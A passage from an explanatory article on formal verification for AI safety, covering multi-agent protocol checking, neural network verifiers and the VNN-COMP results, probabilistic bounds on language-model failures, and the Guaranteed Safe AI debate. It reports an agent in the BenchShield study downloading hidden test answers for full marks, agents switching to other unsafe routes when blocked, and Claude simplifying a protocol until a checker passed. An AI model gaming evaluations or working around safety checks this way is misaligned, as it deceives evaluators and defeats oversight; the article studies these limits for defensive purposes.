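However, three states and two yes-or-no inputs make only twelve combinations. Dobrin and Chmiel also wrote a unit test that covers all twelve, so Kani adds little here. It was much more useful for the spending limit, which had 2⁹⁶ combinations.

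The proof does not cover the riskier calling code, which reads a clock and a lock to work out whether the cooldown has passed and whether a trial is in progress. If two threads could both see that no trial was in progress before either recorded one, `gate_decision` would permit both calls, correctly for the inputs it was given. Kani cannot rule this out because it checks only sequential code. The proof also does not show that the authorisation service approves the right actions, because `gate_decision` decides only whether to call it.

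### Coordination among several agents

When several agents share resources, each can stay within its own limits while the group gets stuck. For example, one agent may lock the code repository and wait for the build server while another has locked the build server and waits for the repository. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses TLC to find such deadlocks before the agents start work.

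An AI model first lists the agents, the locks and the channels on which agents can send messages. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a document or requesting changes, the PlusCal contains an "either/or" branch. TLC explores both options, even if the real agent would almost always choose the same one. TLC checks four properties:

- The agents never deadlock.
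- Two agents never hold the same lock.
- No agent finishes while holding a lock.
- No messages remain unread at the end.

If TLC finds a violation, the AI model uses the trace to repair the protocol. Xia and colleagues describe a case in which a reviewer stopped after giving three approvals, although a developer whose build had failed still needed another review. After the repair, the reviewer waits until every developer has reported that it is finished.

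The researchers tested the system on 48 tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the protocols. For 30 tasks (62.5%), the protocol passed TLC on the first attempt, and the rest passed within four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and every check took less than a minute. Each result covers only a limited number of waiting messages per channel, three by default. On some of the hardest tasks TLC ran out of time, and Claude sometimes simplified the retries and branches until the check could finish. The protocol that passed could then differ from what the task required. TLC also did not check liveness, because a reviewer may have good reasons to keep rejecting work.

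TraceFix relies on a stronger assumption about the AI than containment verification does. TLC checks every choice at the protocol's branches, but its result holds only if the agents otherwise follow the protocol's steps. At runtime, those steps are only instructions in each agent's prompt. A monitor blocks messages on undeclared channels and the use of undeclared locks, but not permitted operations in the wrong order, so agents with a verified protocol can still deadlock.

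Xia and colleagues ran 15 of the tasks with both verified and unverified protocols. Verification reduced the share of runs that ended in deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1%. In a livelock, the agents stay active but make no progress. The researchers also compared four ways of coordinating the agents on all 48 tasks. The results below are for agents that used the small model gpt-5-mini.

| Coordination method | Runs that met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
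|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in prompts, without channel and lock checks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator that performs every lock and message operation | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator enforced the protocol most strictly and had the fewest deadlocks, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt.

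Blocking unsafe actions can similarly reduce the useful work a single agent completes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one of agents that carry out transactions. In that study, safety checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation, because they turned to other unsafe routes. Nobody has yet replicated this result, but it is a good reason to measure how much useful work an agent completes as well as what the boundary blocks.

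### What a limit on actions cannot express

A boundary policy can refer only to what the software records, such as an action's type, its arguments and the current state. It cannot require the agent's messages to be true, because the software cannot determine whether they are. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method. If the agent persuades a person to approve a fraudulent invoice, the gate still pays it exactly once, which satisfies the invariant.

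Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. Under the PocketFlow policy, an agent could read a confidential file in its workspace and then include the contents in a request to an allowed tool, with each step obeying the policy. An engineer could tighten the policy by recording that the agent has read a confidential file and blocking outside messages from then on. This rule is exact enough to prove that a system enforces it, but it would also block harmless messages.

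Sometimes legitimate and illegitimate work differ only in how the agent arrived at its result. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses a TLA+ model of the environments in which researchers test AI agents, and treats the agent as an adversary. In one case, an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It had network access, so it downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and submitted them in the required format. The file passed all ten tests and received full marks.

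The agent had submitted the right kind of file through the permitted route, so no check on the file's format or route could distinguish it from honest work. A stricter network rule might have blocked the download, but the agent was allowed to use the network, and telling a legitimate source from a leaked answer requires judging the page's contents. Zheng and colleagues use AI auditors to make such judgements and record them separately from the properties that TLC checks.

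## Trying to prove properties of a neural network

The proofs in the previous section hold whatever the AI does, so they cannot show that it chooses well. A team may also want a guarantee about the network itself, for example that a barely visible edit to an image never changes how the network classifies it. Researchers have proved such properties for small networks, but not for the large language models that run most agents.

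A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone. In Rust, a layer with five inputs and 50 units could look like this:

```rust
fn layer(w: &[[f32; 5]; 50], b: &[f32; 50], x: &[f32; 5]) -> [f32; 50] {
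    let mut out = [0.0; 50];
    for i in 0..50 {
        let mut sum = b[i];
        for j in 0..5 {
            sum += w[i][j] * x[j];
        }
        out[i] = sum.max(0.0);
    }
    out
}
```

Kani could prove that this function never reads outside its arrays. But a trained network and one with random weights run the same code and differ only in the numbers in `w` and `b`, so the proof would apply to both.

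To check what a network does, a tool must put the network's weights into its formula and reason about all the multiplications together. TLA+ is no better suited, because its model checker, TLC, visits states one at a time, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images.

### Software checkers on network code

CBMC, the engine inside Kani, can in principle check a network whose weights are written into the program. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote 912 small verification problems in C, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters (weights and constants). They knew the right answer to almost all of them in advance, and about half of the properties were true. They gave each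 of eight checkers 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

| Checker | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC was right all 66 times it reported that a property held, but 28% of the violations it reported did not exist. Many of these false alarms came from calls to mathematical functions, such as the exponential, whose code CBMC did not have. Supplying that code removed nearly all the wrong verdicts on the 180 problems that used such functions.

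Network size was a harder problem. ESBMC solved 72 of the 86 problems about single layers, each with at most ten inputs. On one family of complete networks it solved only 16 of 108, and ten of those 16 had layers four units wide. The most realistic networks came from a competition for specialised tools and had layers of 32 to 256 units. CBMC solved 80 of the 331 problems about them, and the other seven checkers solved none.

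The checkers also had bugs. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and smaller test set built from 32 networks, led ESBMC's developers to discover a faulty proof algorithm. On the newer problems, the old version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts, and the 2024 version gave none. The 2025 version solved more problems but made ten mistakes, and the 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114 problems. The researchers help develop ESBMC, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

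### Encoding a ReLU exactly

Specialised tools take advantage of how simple a ReLU is. Its output is either zero or the same as its input, so a solver can treat each unit as a switch with two positions.

Suppose a unit's total *z* must lie between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*. Its output *r* then satisfies four inequalities, in which the switch *d* is 0 or 1:

- *r* ≥ 0
- *r* ≥ *z*
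- *r* ≤ *u* × *d*
- *r* ≤ *z* − *l* × (1 − *d*)

If *d* is 1, the second and fourth lines force *r* to equal *z*. If *d* is 0, the first and third force *r* to be 0. A solver for this kind of problem can search for switch positions and inputs that violate the property. If the solver shows that none exist, the property holds. The encoding is exact, but each undecided unit can double the number of cases.

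### Bounding the output: a worked example

Bound propagation avoids most of this search by calculating a range that the output cannot leave. Consider a tiny network with one input and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This is the absolute value of x. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5.

The simplest method tracks a lowest and highest value for each unit. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because the method bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same x and cannot both reach 1 at once.

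Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. For x from −1 to 0, the first unit is always 0 and the second is at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit is always 0 and the first is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so the property holds.

A tighter method, CROWN, bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, which proves the property without splitting.

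Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below a ReLU, so any such line can serve as its lower bound. If the slopes for the two units are 1 and 0, the lower bound on y is x, which can be as low as −1. If the slopes are equal, the terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum.

The most successful verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, adjusts these slopes automatically, which is the "alpha" in its name. The "beta" part feeds what the tool learns from splitting back into the bounds. In a network with many layers, the lines usually fit less closely with each layer, so the tool needs both techniques. It combines them in a search called branch-and-bound:

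1. Try some inputs in the hope of finding a counterexample.
2. Calculate bounds for the whole region of inputs. If they prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two, either by dividing an input's range or by fixing one ReLU as on in one half and off in the other.
4. Calculate bounds for each half, and keep splitting the parts that remain undecided. The property holds once no undecided part is left.

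### Why splitting becomes expensive

In the worst case, a verifier must split the problem into 2ⁿ parts for a network with *n* undecided ReLUs. Twenty such units give about a million parts, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Dividing the input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Cutting each of five ranges into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 values of a small image gives 10³⁰⁷².

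A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this growth entirely, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A tool can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but a method that could always quickly determine whether one exists could also be used to solve every other problem in the class NP quickly. That class includes many scheduling and routing problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

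The proof shows that a network can encode a logical formula. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero makes each input a true-or-false variable. "At least one of these is true" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − sum of the variables). Combining such pieces turns any formula into a network, and checking whether some input gives a particular output is then equivalent to checking whether the formula can be true. Manino and colleagues use this construction for some of their tests. They also found that the original proof's method of forcing inputs to 0 or 1 did not work, and replaced it with the expression above.

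NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. But it explains why verifiers for large networks are often incomplete, meaning they may fail to prove a true property. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that state-of-the-art tools usually give sound but incomplete results. Soundness means that when a tool reports a proof, the property holds.

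### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The original NP-completeness proof appeared in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver with special support for ReLUs. The main test of Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turning to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the aircraft's situation, and each of its five outputs scores one piece of advice. A property gives a range for each input and a condition on the outputs, so a proof covers every situation in those ranges.

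Researchers have since settled on a standard set of 186 combinations of network and property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Today's tools also run on much faster hardware, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement.

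### What the 2026 competition shows

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, which had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main sets, with 3,373 problems in all. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

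The table shows its results on some of the sets. The limits marked "average" are the total time allowed for a set divided by its number of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Time limit each | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
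| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 480 seconds | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes (average) | 100% |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | Not listed | 60 | 6 minutes (average) | 63% |

The overall figure of 94% is flattering, partly because almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Without them, the share falls to 91%. The winning team also proposed seven of the 24 sets. However, the organisers and proposers removed easy problems from several sets, so the lower scores do not represent typical inputs to those networks.

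The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. In most image-classifier problems, the task is to determine whether the classification stays the same when every pixel may change by a small amount, often 1/255 of the pixel's range. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

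The sentence classifiers are probably the closest to something an AI product might use, since a team could screen messages for a chatbot with one. Another network first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Each property is that the classifier gives the right answer throughout a box containing the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. Only 418 of the 1,080 properties were true, even though the developers had trained the classifiers to satisfy them. The proofs don't cover the network that produces the numbers, so they guarantee nothing about a paraphrase that this network places outside the box.

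Training can make networks easier to verify, but it lowers their accuracy somewhat. The networks in the last row of the table were trained this way. One of them classifies 84% of test images correctly, but alpha-beta-CROWN could prove for only 66% of test images that small changes to the image would leave the correct answer unchanged. When the allowed change was four times as large, accuracy fell to 57% and the percentage proved fell to 35%. Even for these networks, 5% of 60,000 checks did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

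Splitting makes a large difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits, solved 1,551 problems, fewer than half of the winner's total. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded mistakes. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Several established tools made mistakes. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from alpha-beta-CROWN. The organisers can detect a false claim of proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. In the long term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as TLA+ and Lean users already expect.

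### How far this is from a language model

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and passes some of them through exponentials. These operations are curved, so linear functions can only approximate them. A ReLU consists of two linear pieces, so a verifier can represent it exactly once it fixes which piece applies.

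The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers. Their designers kept them small and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. Even so, alpha-beta-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so this set is unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other sets, which is a reason to wait for confirmation of its 200 proofs.

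Some image generators in the competition also contain vision transformers and have at least 500,000 parameters. Verifying them is easier in one respect, because only five input numbers vary.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks on a much larger transformer, GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The checks test whether GPT-2's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. However, the method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, tests found unsound results, in which the method had certified something false. The researchers raised the factor to 2 and found none in 450 tests. This is useful evidence but not a proof, because the factor was chosen by testing.

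The strongest confirmed results for complete transformer classifiers are for networks with about 76,000 parameters. A language model with 70 billion parameters, which is no longer unusually large, is more than 900,000 times bigger.

Standard bound-propagation tools need a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounding lines to fit in the memory of one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods from AI training to spread this data over several GPUs. This allows larger networks, but it does not tighten the bounds or reduce the number of splits.

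Even a perfect version of the GPT-2 result would cover little of what users care about. Prompts consist of separate tokens, so a tiny region around the numbers that represent one prompt probably contains no other real prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ prompts of only 20 tokens. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and reads each token back in, so proving a property of a whole answer involves hundreds or thousands of passes through the network.

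### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most network verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic. A computer rounds after each operation, typically to 32 bits, and AI chips often use 16 or 8. The network that runs therefore differs slightly from the one in the proof.

Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, a function that divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger result. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994, which is smaller. A correct proof that the formula's output never falls as its input rises would therefore not hold for the program.

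The order of operations also matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because the format cannot represent the exact answer. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas doing the subtraction first leaves 1. A GPU adds thousands of products in parallel and may group them differently depending on the hardware, the software library and how many requests it is processing together. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input.

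These differences are usually tiny, but counterexamples often lie close to the boundary between two answers. When Manino and colleagues translated competition networks into C, they could not reproduce the violations for two of 208 properties. They also cite research showing that rounding can invalidate many proofs about networks.

The competition's organisers face the same difficulty. They now run every proposed counterexample on a CPU with one fixed version of the software, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other software or hardware. The verifiers also round their own calculations, though PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU.

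CBMC and ESBMC handle rounding exactly but cannot verify large networks. The specialised verifiers can handle larger networks, but they do not treat rounding exactly. A team using one of them can allow for rounding error by proving a stricter property than it needs, such as that y is at most 1.4 when the real limit is 1.5. This guarantees the real limit only if the team can also show that rounding never changes y by more than 0.1 on the hardware it uses.

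### Bounds on how often a language model fails

Researchers can get a weaker guarantee for much larger language models by working out how probable a bad answer is. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for one prompt at a time. The user supplies a checker, a program that reads a complete answer and accepts or rejects it.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. When an answer is complete, BEAVER runs the checker on it.

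Suppose that partway through the search, the accepted answers have a total probability of 70%, the rejected ones 10%, and the unfinished ones 20%. The probability of an acceptable answer is then between 70% (if all the unfinished answers are rejected) and 90% (if they are all accepted). These bounds are certain for that prompt and can only tighten as the search continues. Sampling 100 answers would instead give an estimate that varies between runs.

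Showing that a prompt is risky is much easier than showing that it is safe. If the user requires at least 99% of answers to be acceptable, BEAVER can classify the prompt as risky once it has found unacceptable answers with a total probability above 1%. To classify it as safe, BEAVER must find and check acceptable answers with a total probability of at least 99%, which may be impractical for long answers because they can vary in so many ways.

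Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for toxic text, insecure code and leaks of private information. BEAVER found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a rigorous sampling method with the same budget. The researchers also sampled instructions that an attacker might add to a request. For every language model and task, at least 42% of these instructions produced a risky prompt, with 95% confidence.

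A low probability of failure is not an invariant, because the bad answer can still occur. Each result applies only to the prompt tested and depends on the checker, which may itself be a neural network that makes mistakes. Extending the results to many prompts requires statistical inference, which assumes that future prompts resemble the sample.

Moon and Varshney treat BEAVER and similar tools as a separate line of work from universal proofs, which allow no failures. They argue that no method acting on the AI itself can provide a universal guarantee. The ACAS Xu proofs show that this claim is too strong for small networks with a few numerical inputs, but it is a fair description of language models today. A team could use BEAVER to compare two versions of an agent on known dangerous prompts, but the result would not be enough to protect payments, because an attacker can choose a prompt that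 nobody tested.

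## Stating what safe behaviour means for a learned component

Even a verifier that could settle any question about a network of any size would need a formula to check, and "the agent behaves safely" is not a formula. A spending limit is fairly easy to turn into a formula, avoiding pedestrians is harder, and nobody knows how to write one that rules out deception.

### Stay within a spending limit

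Suppose the agent may spend up to $100 a day. The gate records the amount and time of every payment it sends, so an engineer can directly write the invariant that the payments sent each day total at most $100.

The company still has to decide which time zone defines a day, whether a refund frees up part of the limit, and how to count a subscription that costs $10 now and $10 every month afterwards. Each question has an answer that software can apply.

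The proof assumes only that the bank charges the amount the gate requested and that the agent has no other way to spend money. As with the gate's other rules, the engineer can state the requirement exactly at the boundary, without considering how the agent chooses its actions.

### Do not hit a pedestrian

A driving network takes in camera images and outputs steering and braking commands. No variable in its inputs or outputs represents a pedestrian, and nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that show one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that engineers can often define safety for the whole vehicle even when they cannot define correct object detection.

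A safety property can require the distance between the car and every pedestrian to stay above zero while the car is moving. No car can guarantee this at all times, because a person can walk into a parked car.

Whether this holds depends on the road and the pedestrian as well as the car. The engineer therefore needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave and respond to it. In a very simple one, the car travels at speed *v* along a straight road and can brake at rate *b*, while a pedestrian walks towards it at a speed of at most *u*. The car needs *v*/*b* seconds to stop. It can avoid a collision by braking now if the gap *d* satisfies:

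*d* > *v*²/2*b* + *uv*/*b*

The first term is the car's stopping distance and the second is how far the pedestrian can walk while the car brakes. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with braking of 5 m/s² and a walking speed of 2 m/s, the gap must be more than 14 metres. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 m/s², it must be more than 70 metres.

The engineer must also decide how the specification should treat a person who steps out from behind a van five metres ahead. It can exclude such cases, which weakens it, or require the car to crawl past every parked van.

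### Do not deceive the user

One possible definition of deception is saying something you believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. To formalise this for an AI agent, an engineer would have to define what the agent's statement means, what the agent believes, what it is trying to achieve and what the user will conclude. Dalrymple and colleagues note that proving an AI never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network, and that ruling out lies raises similar problems.

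The definition also misses true statements that mislead. If asked whether an invoice is genuine, the agent might reply that the supplier is on the approved list without mentioning that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of a genuine photograph shown out of context. Someone modelling a chatbot's effects would not know which readers' minds to include, since the user could post the answer anywhere.

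Accuracy is a narrower property and easier to define. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. The misleading answer about the invoice would still count as accurate under this definition. They found that, under their strict definitions, a system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once.

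A company could instead choose a proxy, such as requiring a quotation from its files for every factual claim. Software can check this, but an agent trained to persuade could learn to pick misleading quotations. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The company could also train a second network to recognise deception and try to prove that the agent's messages never trigger it. The proof would only establish that the second network never flags the messages, so the agent could still deceive in ways that network fails to recognise.

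Asking an AI to write the formula does not solve the problem. In one benchmark reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, language models translated plain English into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Newer models may do much better, but there is no agreed translation of "do not deceive" to check their answers against.

### Why robustness became the usual property

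Most image problems in the neural network verification competition concern robustness, which requires a network to keep the same label when an image changes slightly. Robustness is probably so common because it avoids nearly all the difficulties above. To specify it, an engineer needs one correctly labelled image, but no definition of a pedestrian or world model. The permitted images also form a simple box of inputs, which suits the verifiers' methods.

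The robustness property covers very little of what people mean by "safe". It applies only to the network's labels, and a correct label does not ensure that the car brakes. A network that labelled every image "empty road" would also satisfy it. Requiring the correct label for an original image that shows a pedestrian rules that network out, but the proof no longer applies if the pedestrian takes one step to the left, because many pixels then change by far more than the permitted amount.

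Dalrymple and colleagues explain that, in general, a verifier without a world model can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, while safety usually depends on outcomes. The properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks are closer to what engineers want, because they constrain the advice for a range of situations. But they cover only the advice, and do not establish that two aircraft following it will avoid a collision.

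### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose building Guaranteed Safe AI systems, each with a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it does not. It can check each output separately, so nobody has to understand the AI's internal workings.

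They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
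| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches at least level 8, where it can calculate how much it has left unchecked. A high level for one component doesn't compensate for a low level in another. If the world model is only at level 1, a trained simulator that nobody understands, even a level 10 proof could depend on the simulator's mistakes.

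The world model can allow a set of human behaviours, such as any walking speed up to 2 m/s, so it does not have to predict exactly what people will do. The verifier must then cover every behaviour in the set.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. The property holds for the whole hour with a probability of at least 96% if the error rate is one in a million per step, but the guaranteed probability is less than 3% if the rate is one in 10,000.

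Two of the co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had made a stronger claim in 2023 in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. They argued that to be sure an AGI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons, people must never run a version without a proof that it meets those requirements. Hardware would check the proof before running the program.

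Proof may be impossible even if nothing weaker would be enough. "Never lies" has the same problems as "do not deceive".

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols, while harm happens in the physical world. Engineers formally verified properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this ruled out only faults in the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

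Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be useful without being exact. It must be sound, meaning that it allows everything that could really happen, but it may also allow things that could not. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann suggests checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells. The test would reject any virus with a protein that might let it into a cell, including some viruses that are useful in gene therapy. Ammann acknowledges that building defences on this test is beyond current capabilities.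 Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that this kind of proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Omohundro gives a more practical answer in a comment on Ammann's article. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would establish only that a synthesis machine cannot make anything else. This replaces "harmless" with "on the list", which an engineer can state exactly. Whether the listed sequences are safe then depends on the board's judgement.

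Dickson also objects that even a perfect model needs complete data about the starting conditions. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that a bound is often enough, for example that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. A maximum is enough for the pedestrian's walking speed, but it does not help if the car has failed to detect the pedestrian.

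Dickson's third objection is about deployment. A buyer might be able to check a proof about a machine but not whether the machine they received is the one in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These could reduce the need for inspections, but Ammann's 2026 plan for a research programme still lists the link between proof and system as an open challenge, so the objection stands for now.

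They also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expects it to speed up proofs but not to produce good enough world models until it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI to help people write models and find gaps in them much sooner. Specula's success in writing design models of software supports Ammann, but its agents could test their models against running code, and nobody can test a model of the human body as easily.

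Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. One critic, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, objects in a comment that advocates use closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to argue that guarantees are necessary. That is a fair criticism of the broadest claims.

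Ammann suggests a way to limit manipulation in some tasks without having to define manipulation. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then choose only between giving that answer and declining, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information and leave almost no room for a hidden message. This could work for a calculation with a single solution, but not for an email to a customer.

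### What Safeguarded AI has changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme originally led by Dalrymple. The first plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

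In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper and redirected the money to open-source tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann took over as director and wrote the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. It says that rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

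The most concrete applied work ARIA describes is on pharmaceutical supply chains. A team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes and is now working with companies on AI tools. This groundwork is useful, but it has not yet produced an AI controller with a safety guarantee.

In the cybersecurity work, teams will build software components with machine-checked proofs while a separate team attacks them. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the teams from its first call. The programme ends in late 2027.

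ARIA presents the change as a response to the speed of AI progress, not as a concession to critics. But the change moves the programme towards software, where Dickson also expects formal verification to be most useful. Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems as the tools mature, including systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

### Shields and the Simplex architecture

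In a Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the system, but a monitor switches control to a simpler, verified fallback before the situation becomes dangerous. A runtime shield is similar, but it checks each action the learned controller proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones.

Both rely on a set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe under any behaviour the world model allows. The monitor lets the learned controller act only if the next state is certain to be recoverable. "The system is in a recoverable state" is then an inductive invariant, whatever network is used as the learned controller. It holds at the start, the monitor's check preserves it while the learned controller is acting, and the fallback is proved to preserve it the rest of the time.

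This answers another of Dickson's objections, that guarantees would cover only short periods. The monitor checks only a step or two ahead, but the invariant holds for as long as the world model is right.

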